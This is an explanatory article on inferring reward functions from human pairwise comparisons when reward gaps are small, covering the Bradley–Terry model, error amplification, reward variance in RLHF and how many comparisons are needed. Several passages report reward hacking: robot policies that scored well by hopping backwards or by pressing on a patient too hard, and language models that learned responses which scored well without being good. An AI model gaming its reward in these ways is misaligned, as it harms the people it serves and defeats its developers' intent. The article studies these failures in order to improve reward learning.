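# Recovering reward functions from human preferences when reward differences between states are small

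## How comparisons are turned into a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each situation the agent can be in. Programmers often write this function by hand, but they can also infer it by showing people pairs of behaviours, asking which they prefer, and finding the reward function that best explains the answers. The inference is fairly easy when one behaviour is much better than the other. When the two are nearly as good, people's answers split almost evenly, which is hard to distinguish from an exactly even split. Two mostly statistical questions are how much harder this makes the inference and how far collecting more answers would help. A very small task is enough to set them up.

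A cleaning robot works in a flat with a hall, a kitchen and a study. Its *state* is the room it occupies, and its *action* at each time step is to stay there or move to either of the other rooms. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The owner does not care about the hall, cares very slightly about the kitchen and cares a great deal about the study, so each time step earns a reward of 0 in the hall, 0.1 in the kitchen and 1 in the study. The robot's goal is to maximise its total discounted reward, in which a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, staying in the study forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while staying in the kitchen is worth 1 and staying in the hall is worth 0. The best policy is therefore to go to the study and stay there.

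People usually compare behaviours by watching *segments*, which are short sequences of states and actions, such as moving from the hall to the kitchen and then staying there for a step. The *partial return* of a segment is the sum of the rewards along it, in this case 0 + 0.1. Comparing two single states is the same as comparing two one-step segments, and most of the arithmetic below uses that case.

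### Why ask for comparisons

The robot's owner could write down the three numbers, but this is not possible for harder tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

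Recent evidence suggests that policies can still easily satisfy written rewards in the wrong way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the reward functions that come with several robotics benchmarks. On one benchmark's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies reached comparable scores, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. There were only two raters, both of them authors, but there is little doubt that hopping backwards is an unnatural way to walk. Experience does not seem to protect designers from these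 failures. Shi and Knox (2026) note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that even experts commonly design rewards by trial and error.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a rater may be unable to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better. Christiano and colleagues found in practice that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also replaced the people with a program that knew the true reward and supplied either comparisons or exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robotics tasks, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to fit. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. The stronger reason to use comparisons is therefore that people can give them more consistently, rather than that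 the algorithm learns better from them.

Learning from comparisons avoids the difficulty of writing a reward by hand, but inferring the reward is also difficult and can fail. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Inference needs a preference model, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each answer once the reward function is fixed. Nearly all work in this area uses the rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two options A and B with rewards r_A and r_B,

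P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ(x) rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. The model therefore predicts that people choose equally rewarding options equally often, and choose the better option more often as the difference in reward grows. Equivalently, the log odds of choosing A, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal β(r_A − r_B). Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting how often one player beats another from the difference between their points. For longer segments, researchers usually replace r_A and r_B with partial returns, though Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond to a segment's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour.

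The factor β is the choice sensitivity. A derivation in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows what it means. It assumes that a person's impression of each option is its true reward plus a random error, and that the person picks the option with the higher impression. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of width b, the chance of picking A is exactly σ((r_A − r_B)/b). So β is 1/b, and wider errors mean lower sensitivity and noisier choices. Normally distributed errors would give a slightly different curve, the older Thurstone model. Both models are assumptions about how people choose, and real choices depart from them.

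Multiplying every reward by 100 and dividing β by 100 leaves the product β(r_A − r_B) unchanged, and with it every choice probability. A flat with rewards 0, 10 and 100 and β = 0.01 therefore produces the same choice probabilities as one with rewards 0, 0.1 and 1 and β = 1. Xing (2026) states in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that if one β governs all the comparisons and the analyst ignores it, the fitted reward is β times the true one. Whether a reward difference is small therefore depends on the noise in the choices. With β = 50, the owner would choose the kitchen over the hall 99.3 per cent of the time, so a difference of 0.1 between them would be easy to recover.

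Knox and colleagues drop β from their formulas for this reason, and we set β = 1 from here on. The reward gap Δ between two options is then their difference in true reward, measured in units of the choice noise. This convention works only if all comparisons share the same sensitivity β, because β does not cancel if it varies between pairs.

The model gives the following probabilities for the three rooms. The last column shows what they would be if the kitchen were worth no more than the hall.

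| Choice | Reward gap Δ | Probability | Probability if the kitchen were worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen over hall | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| Study over kitchen | 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.731 |
| Study over hall | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The choice between kitchen and hall is a near tie. These comparisons can show the kitchen's extra 0.1 only through the differences between the last two columns, which are 2.5 percentage points in one row, 2 in another, and 0 in the third.

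Noise in the owner's answers makes it possible to infer the sizes of the reward gaps. An owner who never erred would always pick the kitchen over the hall and the study over the hall, so the answers would not show that one gap is ten times the other. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, given unlimited data, comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise carry more information about the reward than noiseless comparisons, which reveal only order.

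### Fitting the reward

The standard way to go from answers to rewards is maximum likelihood: choose the reward function under which the answers that people actually gave are most probable. In practice one maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of

ln σ(r(chosen option) − r(rejected option)).

Suppose the owner compares kitchen and hall 1,000 times and picks the kitchen 525 times. Let Δ be the kitchen's reward minus the hall's. The sum of the log probabilities is 525 ln σ(Δ) + 475 ln σ(−Δ), and its slope with respect to Δ is 525 − 1000σ(Δ). The slope is zero where σ(Δ) = 0.525, which gives Δ = ln(525/475) ≈ 0.10. With a single pair, the fitted gap is the log odds of the observed shares.

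When all three pairs are compared, the gap from hall to kitchen and the gap from kitchen to study must add up to the gap from hall to study, so two free numbers have to fit three observed shares. Real counts rarely agree perfectly, so the fit is a compromise. Comparisons with the study therefore also help estimate the gap between kitchen and hall. Only gaps enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every room has no effect on the comparisons. The analyst has to fix the zero point by convention, for example by setting the hall to 0. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, instead require the numbers to sum to zero, which would turn 0, 0.1 and 1 into about −0.37, −0.27 and 0.63, with the same gaps.

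This procedure is logistic regression, the usual statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numerical inputs. The outcome is which option the person chose, and the input is the difference between the two options. Zhao describes the training of reward models as "logistic regression on reward differences". Machine-learning researchers minimise the same sum with its sign reversed, which they call cross-entropy loss. If the fitted model gives a 0.731 probability that the person will choose the study over the hall, choosing the study adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing the hall adds 1.31.

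The method also needs a rule for raters who don't choose between two clips. Christiano and colleagues let raters call the clips equally good, and counted that answer as half a vote for each. If a rater could not compare the clips, they discarded the pair. This distinction matters for near ties because half a vote each way pulls the fitted reward difference towards zero, while a discarded pair has no effect on it.

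### Rewards computed from features

A separate number for every state is practical for three rooms and hopeless for a robot with a camera. The usual remedy is to describe each state s by a list of d measured properties, its features φ(s), and to compute the reward as a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

The unknowns are now the d weights, and the probability of choosing A over B is σ(w·(φ(A) − φ(B))). This is still a logistic regression, with the feature differences as inputs and the weights as coefficients. Shi and Knox use the example of car journeys, with features such as a trip's duration and cost. Suppose a passenger's reward falls by 0.1 for every minute and by 0.2 for every dollar. A 20-minute trip for 6 dollars has a reward of −3.2, and a 25-minute trip for 4 dollars has a reward of −3.3. The gap is 0.1, the same as between the kitchen and the hall, so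 two options can be nearly tied in reward even when they differ plainly in features such as time and price.

A linear formula can still describe a reward that is nonlinear in the state, because the features may themselves be complicated functions of the state. In the prominent case of language models, the state is a prompt, the action is a response, and the features usually come from a pre-trained network with its last layer removed, as Zhu and colleagues explain. They hold those features fixed to simplify the mathematics and fit only the linear weights, whereas developers often keep training the whole network. Christiano and colleagues also used neural networks for the reward, with no hand-made features for the Atari games.

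The table of separate numbers is a special case of the linear formula in which each room has its own feature, equal to 1 in that room and 0 elsewhere. Here φ(hall) = (1, 0, 0), φ(kitchen) = (0, 1, 0) and φ(study) = (0, 0, 1). The weights (0, 0.1, 1) are then the rewards, and d equals the number of states.

### What counts as recovering the reward

Researchers use "recovering" the reward to mean three different things, and a method can achieve one but not another. The most demanding is recovering the reward values, up to changes that don't matter for the purpose at hand. A weaker one is recovering the order of the states, which Sun and colleagues argue is all a developer needs to pick the best of several candidate responses from a language model. The third is recovering the best policy. Knox and colleagues count a learned reward as equivalent to the true one if both have the same set of optimal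 policies. Skalse and colleagues put all three under a single test, which is whether the learned reward gives the same result as the true one for whatever one wants to compute from it.

In the flat, where the true rewards are 0, 0.1 and 1, three possible results of fitting compare like this:

| Learned reward (hall, kitchen, study) | Values right? | Order right? | Best policy right? |
|---|---|---|---|
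| 5, 5.1, 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 0.6, 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.1, 0, 1 | no | no | yes |

The best policy seems the easiest of the three to recover here only because the study is always within reach, so all three rewards send the robot there. The result changes if the robot starts in the kitchen and the study door sticks, so that an attempt to enter succeeds one time in five and otherwise leaves the robot stuck in the hall for good. Under the true reward, the attempt is worth 0.2 per step on average and staying in the kitchen is worth 0.1, so the robot should try the door. The learned reward 0, 0.6, 1 ranks the rooms correctly but keeps the robot in the kitchen, because 0.6 is more than 0.2, whereas the learned reward 0.1, 0, 1 swaps the hall and the kitchen but still sends the robot to the door.

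## When a small reward difference matters

Near ties are hard to learn from, but perhaps nobody needs to learn from them, because choosing the wrong one of two almost equally good options loses almost no reward. Whether this argument works depends mostly on how one uses the learned reward afterwards.

### The argument that near ties are harmless

Someone who takes option B when option A is better loses only the reward gap between them, Δ, so mistakes lose the least reward on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. If a learner asks for one comparison and follows the answer, the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of σ(−Δ) that the answer is wrong, and the average loss is Δσ(−Δ). For the kitchen and the hall, whose gap is 0.1, the average loss is about 0.05. For a gap of 5 it is about 0.03, because the answer is almost never wrong. The average loss peaks at 0.28, for a gap of about 1.3,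 so it is greater for moderate gaps than for near ties.

The same reasoning applies to a choice among many options. If every estimated reward is within ε of the true one, choosing the option with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε of true reward, because the chosen option may be ε worse than its estimate and the best option ε better. With estimates this accurate, a developer who samples ten responses from a language model and sends the user the one with the highest estimated reward loses at most 2ε compared with sending the best of the ten.

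The argument assumes that a gap that is small relative to the noise also matters little. This fails in the version of the flat with rewards of 0, 10 and 100 and β = 0.01. If those numbers are dollars, an owner who gets the kitchen and the hall the wrong way round loses 10 dollars a step, even though the comparison is a near tie. The argument also assumes that the learner chooses only once, that people compare everything that is at stake, and that the learned reward is used only to pick among existing options. All of these assumptions tend to fail in reinforcement learning.

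### Repeating a small mistake

A robot is standing in a corridor, where it is slightly in the way, and it can move into a cupboard. The true reward is −0.01 for each step in the corridor and 0 for each step in the cupboard, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The best policy is to leave at once, which is worth 0. Staying forever is worth

−0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1.

Suppose the learner gets the cupboard right but puts the corridor's reward at +0.01. This mistake is easy to make because a person comparing one step in each place would prefer the cupboard only 50.25 per cent of the time, and it takes a great many answers to determine the sign of so small a difference. Under the learned reward, staying forever is worth +1, so the robot stays. Because of an error of 0.02 a step, the robot loses 1, a hundred times the 0.01 it would lose by staying for a single step.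 The multiplier is 1/(1 − γ), known as the effective horizon. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999.

The loss is large because the error in the learned reward is fixed, so the robot makes the same mistake every time it decides whether to leave the corridor. A robot that ignored the reward and tossed a fair coin at each step would lose only about 0.01 on average, because it would soon leave.

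A loss of 1 spread over about a hundred steps is only 0.01 a step. This is reassuring if everything else in the task is also rewarded step by step, but less so when a small lasting reward competes with a large one-off reward. Suppose that entering the cupboard earns a single reward of 0.99. Leaving is now worth 0.99, but the learned reward still makes staying worth 1, so the robot stays and loses 1.99. People would easily recognise the value of the one-off reward, but the robot gives it up because of an error in a reward of 0.01.

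If every state's estimated reward is within ε of the truth, the policy that is best under the estimates loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This is the limit for a single choice multiplied by the effective horizon. In the corridor, the learner misestimates the reward at only one of the two places, which halves the limit to 2, and the loss in the example with the payment is almost that large.

Optimisation also makes harmful errors more likely to affect behaviour. If the learner had put the corridor at −0.03, an error of the same size in the other direction, the robot would have left and lost nothing. When the estimate is equally likely to be 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low, the robot stays half the time. But if the robot can choose among ten such corridors, with independent errors, at least one of them looks better than the cupboard in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*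 (2026), a survey of the statistics of the field, similarly argues that a language model's reward model has to be reliable for the responses that training will steer towards, and that a good fit to the existing labels does not ensure this. The survey counts analysing this error amplification among the most important open problems.

### Gaps in states, segments and actions

A claim that a gap is small should specify what is being compared. Two states can differ in reward, two segments in partial return, and two actions in long-run value, which is the discounted total reward from taking the action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The table gives all three differences for some simple cases, with γ = 0.99. The corridor segments are 100 steps long, and the study and the hall give rewards of 1 and 0 per step, as before.

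| Case | Gap in the first step's reward | Gap in partial return | Gap in long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor or cupboard, free to move later | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Corridor or cupboard, locked in afterwards | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Study then hall, or hall then study, after which the task ends | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Study then hall, or hall then study, after which the robot stays put for good | 1 | 0 | 98 |

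Under the usual model, people's answers depend on the difference in partial return. A person who watches a hundred steps in each place prefers the cupboard 73.1 per cent of the time, so a near tie between two states need not be a near tie between segments. How much a wrong action matters, however, depends on the difference in long-run value. In each of the last two rows, the clips have the same total reward, so a rater who adds up the rewards is exactly indifferent. That is nearly correct in one row, but in the other the long-run values differ by 98 because one clip ends with the robot in the study for good. A rater who judges by regret, as Knox and colleagues argue people do, would take into account where each clip ends.

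The small action gaps in the first row are consistent with the loss of 1 worked out earlier, because a policy's total loss is the discounted sum of its action gaps at each step. Staying for one more step and then leaving loses only 0.01, but a robot that never leaves loses 0.01 at every step, and the discounted losses add up to 1. A designer who checked each decision separately would see only the small individual losses, so every mistake would look trivial.

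### Slow training when scores are close

Small reward differences can matter for language models too, even though the usual set-up involves only a single choice. A model receives a prompt, writes a whole response and gets one score, and its response has no effect on the next prompt. Mistaking which of two nearly equal responses is better therefore does little harm. But the score is also used to train the model, and training depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

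Policy gradient, the usual training method, samples responses and makes those that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely, with larger changes for scores further from the average. Suppose a model writes response A with probability p and response B otherwise, and A scores s more than B. The average score then rises with the log odds of A at the rate p(1 − p)s. At p = 0.5, this slope is 0.25 when s is 1 and 0.0025 when s is 0.01. If training takes small steps proportional to the slope, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore takes a hundred times as many steps when s is 0.01, even though both sets of scores rank A first.

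Slow progress matters only if some response is better than A. Suppose A and B score 0.51 and 0.50, and a third response, C, scores 1, but the model writes C only once in 10,000 attempts. Nearly every sample is then A or B, so training has almost no reward difference to learn from, even though always writing C would nearly double the average score.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that this happens generally. For a given prompt, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the scores raised to the power 2/3, however far the average is from the best possible score. They then trained GPT-2 and T5-base, two small and now old models, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of these contained many prompts on which the model's responses all scored about equally badly, and reinforcement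 learning improved its responses to those prompts only slightly. Raising the learning rate did not adequately fix this. Supervised training on good answers beforehand worked better. On some datasets, answers for 1 per cent of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached with answers for all of them.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reward models. Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. The paper contrasts accuracy with *reward variance*, the variance of the model's scores over the responses the policy tends to write. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses, so it is low when the two scores in most pairs are nearly the same.

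In their main theorem, Razin and colleagues prove that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes a training time of at least a constant times V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. This minimum applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Shrinking all score differences by a factor of 1,000 cuts V by a factor of a million, which raises the minimum time a hundredfold. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. It assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

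A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give them all nearly equal scores, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee high reward variance. For policies with a separate adjustable parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow while an almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate model in their proof gives one good response a high score and all the others low scores, ranking those others almost entirely in the wrong order. The policy soon learns to produce the good response, so the order of the others hardly matters.

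To test this on real models, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement to provide the ground-truth reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the ground-truth scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt. They then rescaled the scores of all six to the same overall spread.

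| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the dataset's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
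| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. This is expected, since half of the prompts contributed almost nothing to training. The compression was artificial, so the result for the unaltered ground truth is more informative. During roughly the first pass through the training prompts, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After rescaling, a variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of the variation in the true reward was between responses to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which does not help in choosing a response. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell, as the policy found responses that scored well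 without being good.

Reward variance predicts the increase in the learned reward better than the increase in the true reward. In the main experiment, its correlation with the increase after half a pass through the training prompts was 0.98 for the learned reward and 0.83 for the true reward. In three further experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia, its correlations with the increase in the true reward were only 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. Accuracy alone did no better, and an average of variance and accuracy usually did best. These figures are rough because each experiment used only a handful of reward models.

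The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model can separate one policy's typical responses well and another's poorly. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. RM-Tulu-V2-8B scores 74.5 on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scores 90.9. For a version of Llama-3.2-1B that had received only supervised training, RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised the true reward more, by 0.32 compared with 0.28. For the instruction-tuned version, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised it more, by 0.12 compared with 0.10. A third model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and never produced the largest gains in true reward.

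This is consistent with the view of Sun and colleagues that order is enough for picking the best of several responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that purpose. The spacing between scores matters only when the scores are used to train the policy.

Multiplying all the scores by a large number widens the gaps between them, but it also multiplies the sampling noise in the gradient, and it did not change the results in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, instead push the scores for each prompt as far apart as a fixed range allows, while keeping their order and average. In experiments with two reward models and four training runs for each method, Pythia reached a higher true reward with their method than with GRPO, a common policy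 gradient method, in the same number of steps.

The original GRPO already enlarges small differences, because it divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. Scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Stretching the first set into the second would therefore not change GRPO's update, so the gains that Yang and colleagues report must come from prompts where their method changes the relative spacing of the scores.

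Dividing by the spread has its own drawback. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that a group of responses whose rewards differ only slightly can then change the policy a lot. If the scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 carry errors of about 0.05, much of that change may be in the wrong direction. Some developers leave out the division, as Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* when they trained models on writing and instruction-following. Close scores then have little influence on training again.

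## How many comparisons a small difference requires

The kitchen in the robot's flat has a reward 0.1 higher than the hall, so under the Bradley–Terry model the owner prefers it 52.5 per cent of the time. A learner can estimate which room is better by asking the same question many times and taking the majority answer. The number of answers it needs grows with the inverse square of the reward gap, so a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many answers.

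### The inverse-square law

The logistic function is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/4 near zero, so when the reward difference Δ between two options is small, the better option wins each comparison with a probability of about 1/2 + Δ/4. After n comparisons, it leads by nΔ/2 wins on average, with a standard deviation of about √n wins. The average lead grows faster than the standard deviation, but when Δ is small, it takes many comparisons to exceed it.

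For the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time, the average lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations. Setting nΔ/2 equal to 1.645√n gives

n ≈ (2 × 1.645/Δ)² ≈ 10.8/Δ².

A gap of 1 therefore takes about 10 answers by the normal approximation, or 11 by an exact count. Ranking the kitchen and the hall takes about 1,080. After that many answers, the kitchen leads by 54 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 33. Ranking the corridor and the cupboard, whose rewards differ by 0.01 a step, takes about 108,000. Being right 99 per cent of the time takes twice as many answers in each case.

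If both rooms are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, no rule for picking the better room from the same answers is right more often than a majority vote. The calculation treats the answers as independent, so a thousand answers from one owner who remembers the previous ones provide much less information than a thousand independent answers.

The 1,000 answers used earlier to fit the kitchen's reward were too few to show which room is better. The fitted gap of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.063, which gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.02 to 0.22, so the hall might still be the better room.

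### Are near ties the most informative comparisons?

Zhao warns that labels may become noisy and expensive when the two options are too similar. In statistical theory, however, similar options seem preferable because they give more information per comparison. *Fisher information* measures how precisely data determine an unknown number, and its inverse is roughly the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate. The information that one comparison gives about a reward gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option, and it is greatest when the options are exactly tied.

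The formula follows from the way the learner computes the gap. The observed share of votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. The learner converts this share into log odds, and near p the log odds change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as the share does. The variance of the fitted gap is therefore

p(1 − p)/n × 1/(p(1 − p))² = 1/(n·p(1 − p)).

When both options are equally likely to be chosen, this variance is 4/n, and it rises as the choices become more predictable. The table shows the standard error for a thousand comparisons and the number of comparisons needed to reduce it to a tenth of the gap.

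| Reward gap Δ | Probability of choosing the better option | Standard error after 1,000 comparisons | Standard error relative to the gap | Comparisons for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.063 | 632% | 4,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.063 | 63% | 40,100 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.071 | 7.1% | 509 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.115 | 4.8% | 228 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.388 | 7.8% | 602 |

The standard error is smallest for near ties, but it hardly changes between a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 1. Learning which option is better requires an error that is small relative to the gap, and near ties have the largest relative error in the table. The relative error is smallest at a gap of about 2.4, where people choose the better option 92 per cent of the time.

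Absolute error is the right measure when comparisons are used to estimate the weights of a reward function, because those weights determine many other gaps. The passenger in the earlier example loses 0.1 of reward for every minute and 0.2 for every dollar. A journey that is 5 minutes shorter than another but costs 2 dollars more is better by only 0.1. If reward is linear in time and price, the learner can ask instead about a journey that is 50 minutes shorter and costs 20 dollars more, which is better by 1. A thousand answers give an estimate of this larger gap with a standard error of 0.071. The smaller gap is a tenth of the larger one, so its standard error is 0.0071. Reaching the same precision by asking about the smaller gap directly would take 79 times as many answers.

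With features, the information in a comparison depends on p(1 − p) multiplied by the square of the feature difference. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, therefore recommend pairs that differ widely in their features but only moderately in reward. They tested eight rules for choosing which pairs of language-model responses to label, using two datasets and three models with up to 8 billion parameters. One rule chose the pairs that the current reward model predicted to be closest to a tie, and another chose the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Two other rules maximised the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine all the weights together. Reward models trained on the pairs these two rules chose ranked new responses more accurately and more consistently than those trained with either of the first two. An existing reward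 model, rather than people, supplied the labels, so the experiment leaves out any extra mistakes people make when a pair is nearly tied.

According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the case for choosing pairs with the largest gaps depends on the assumption that their labels are more reliable. They probably are, but a reliable label can still contain very little information. Shen and colleagues compare such a label to the result of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which is reliable but adds almost nothing to what we know about either player.

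### When the gap is too large

With a gap of 10, people pick the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons. A single answer is enough to tell which option is better, but measuring the gap to within 10 per cent takes about 22,000 answers. More than a third of datasets of that size contain no answer that favours the worse option. For those datasets, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of the gap, because a larger gap always fits better.

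It is therefore hard to estimate the size of a large reward difference from comparisons, and hard to tell which of two nearly tied states is better. The size matters whenever an agent must choose between a small chance of a large reward and a small but certain one, as the robot does at the sticking study door.

This problem appears in theoretical guarantees as a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by κ, the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all possible gaps. At a gap of x, 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ, which is 4 at a tie, 5.1 at a gap of 1, 150 at a gap of 5 and 22,000 at a gap of 10. They prove that their method finds a policy within ε of the best one if the number of labels is proportional to κ²/ε², multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the task.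 This upper bound may be pessimistic. For a single pair, the variance formula above contains κ only to the first power.

The exponential factor comes partly from the shape of the logistic function, not only from cautious proofs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that an error in an estimated probability is divided by the function's slope to give the error in reward, and the slope is close to zero at large reward gaps. Some training methods compare each new response from a language model with one from a fixed and weaker model. A response whose reward is higher than the weak one's by 5 wins 99.33 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 5.1 wins 99.39 per cent. The difference of 0.1 between the two good responses therefore changes the win rate by only 0.06 percentage points. If people compared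 the two directly, the better one would win 52.5 per cent of the time, which is 2.5 points more than if they were equally good.

Their remedy is to replace the weaker model at intervals with the best policy learned so far, so that new responses never win too easily. They prove that, under a linear model of preferences, the number of comparisons needed then grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with labels from a reward model. After two rounds, the versions trained with and without the fixed opponent beat the original model almost equally often, 86.83 and 86.95 per cent of the time, but their average rewards were further apart, at −4.09 and −3.35. For the next round, the paper's table shows a higher average reward with the fixed opponent. This contradicts the paper's text and main results, so two entries may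 have been swapped.

### Comparing both options with a third

A learner can also estimate the gap between the kitchen and the hall by having people compare each with the study, then subtracting one fitted gap from the other. These choices are clearer, since people find the kitchen and the hall hard to tell apart. But the learner has to measure two gaps, and the errors in both enter the result.

If half of n answers go to each comparison, the variance of the difference is

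2/n × (1/0.2055 + 1/0.1966) ≈ 19.9/n,

where 0.2055 and 0.1966 are the values of p(1 − p) for the study against the kitchen and against the hall. Direct comparison gives 4.0/n. The route through the study thus needs about five times as many answers, or 5,400 instead of 1,080 for 95 per cent reliability. A factor of four comes from splitting the answers between two measurements and adding their errors. The remaining factor of 1.24 comes from saturation, as each comparison with the study is slightly more predictable than a near tie.

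The saturation part grows quickly as the difference in reward increases. If the study were worth 5 more than the hall instead of 1, the indirect route would need about 140 times as many answers as the direct one, and if it were worth 10 more, about 21,000 times as many. The learner has to detect a change in how consistent the owner's answers are, and when the difference is large, the answers are already so consistent that their consistency barely changes.

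Indirect comparison needs fewer extra answers when its results serve several purposes. If plenty of earlier data have already fixed the gap between the study and the hall, the learner has to compare only the kitchen with the study, which takes just 21 per cent more answers than comparing it directly with the hall. The number of extra answers also falls when many states are nearly tied. If ten rooms are as close together as the kitchen and the hall, and the learner divides its answers evenly among all 45 pairs, each pair gets few answers, although the other comparisons help to fix its gap. Comparing every room with the study then takes 2.8 times as many answers in total as this even split for the same precision, instead of five times as many.

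### Longer segments

Small differences add up over a clip, so comparing longer clips takes fewer answers. Telling the corridor from the cupboard takes about 108,000 answers with single-step clips, 1,080 with ten-step clips and 10 with hundred-step clips. The total viewing time also falls, from 216,000 steps with single-step clips to 2,000 with hundred-step clips. These figures assume that people judge long clips with no more noise than short ones. If their errors build up independently at every step, hundred-step clips cut the number of answers by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

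The saving also depends on the small difference recurring throughout the clip. Suppose two ten-step clips are identical except that the robot spends one step in the kitchen in the first and in the hall in the second. Their partial returns differ by 0.1, the same as if people saw only that step. If the first clip also includes five more steps in the study than the second, the gap is about 5 regardless of the kitchen's reward, so people's answers provide almost no information about the kitchen.

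Longer segments also make it harder to assign credit to individual states. People who compare "kitchen, then study" with "hall, then hall" respond to a gap of 1.1. This gap fits the true rewards of 0.1 for the kitchen and 1 for the study, but it fits equally well if the two values are swapped. More answers about the same two clips determine the sum more precisely but don't show how it splits between the rooms. The learner needs other clips in which the two rooms appear in different proportions, and a robot that always passes through the kitchen on its way to the study may not produce them.

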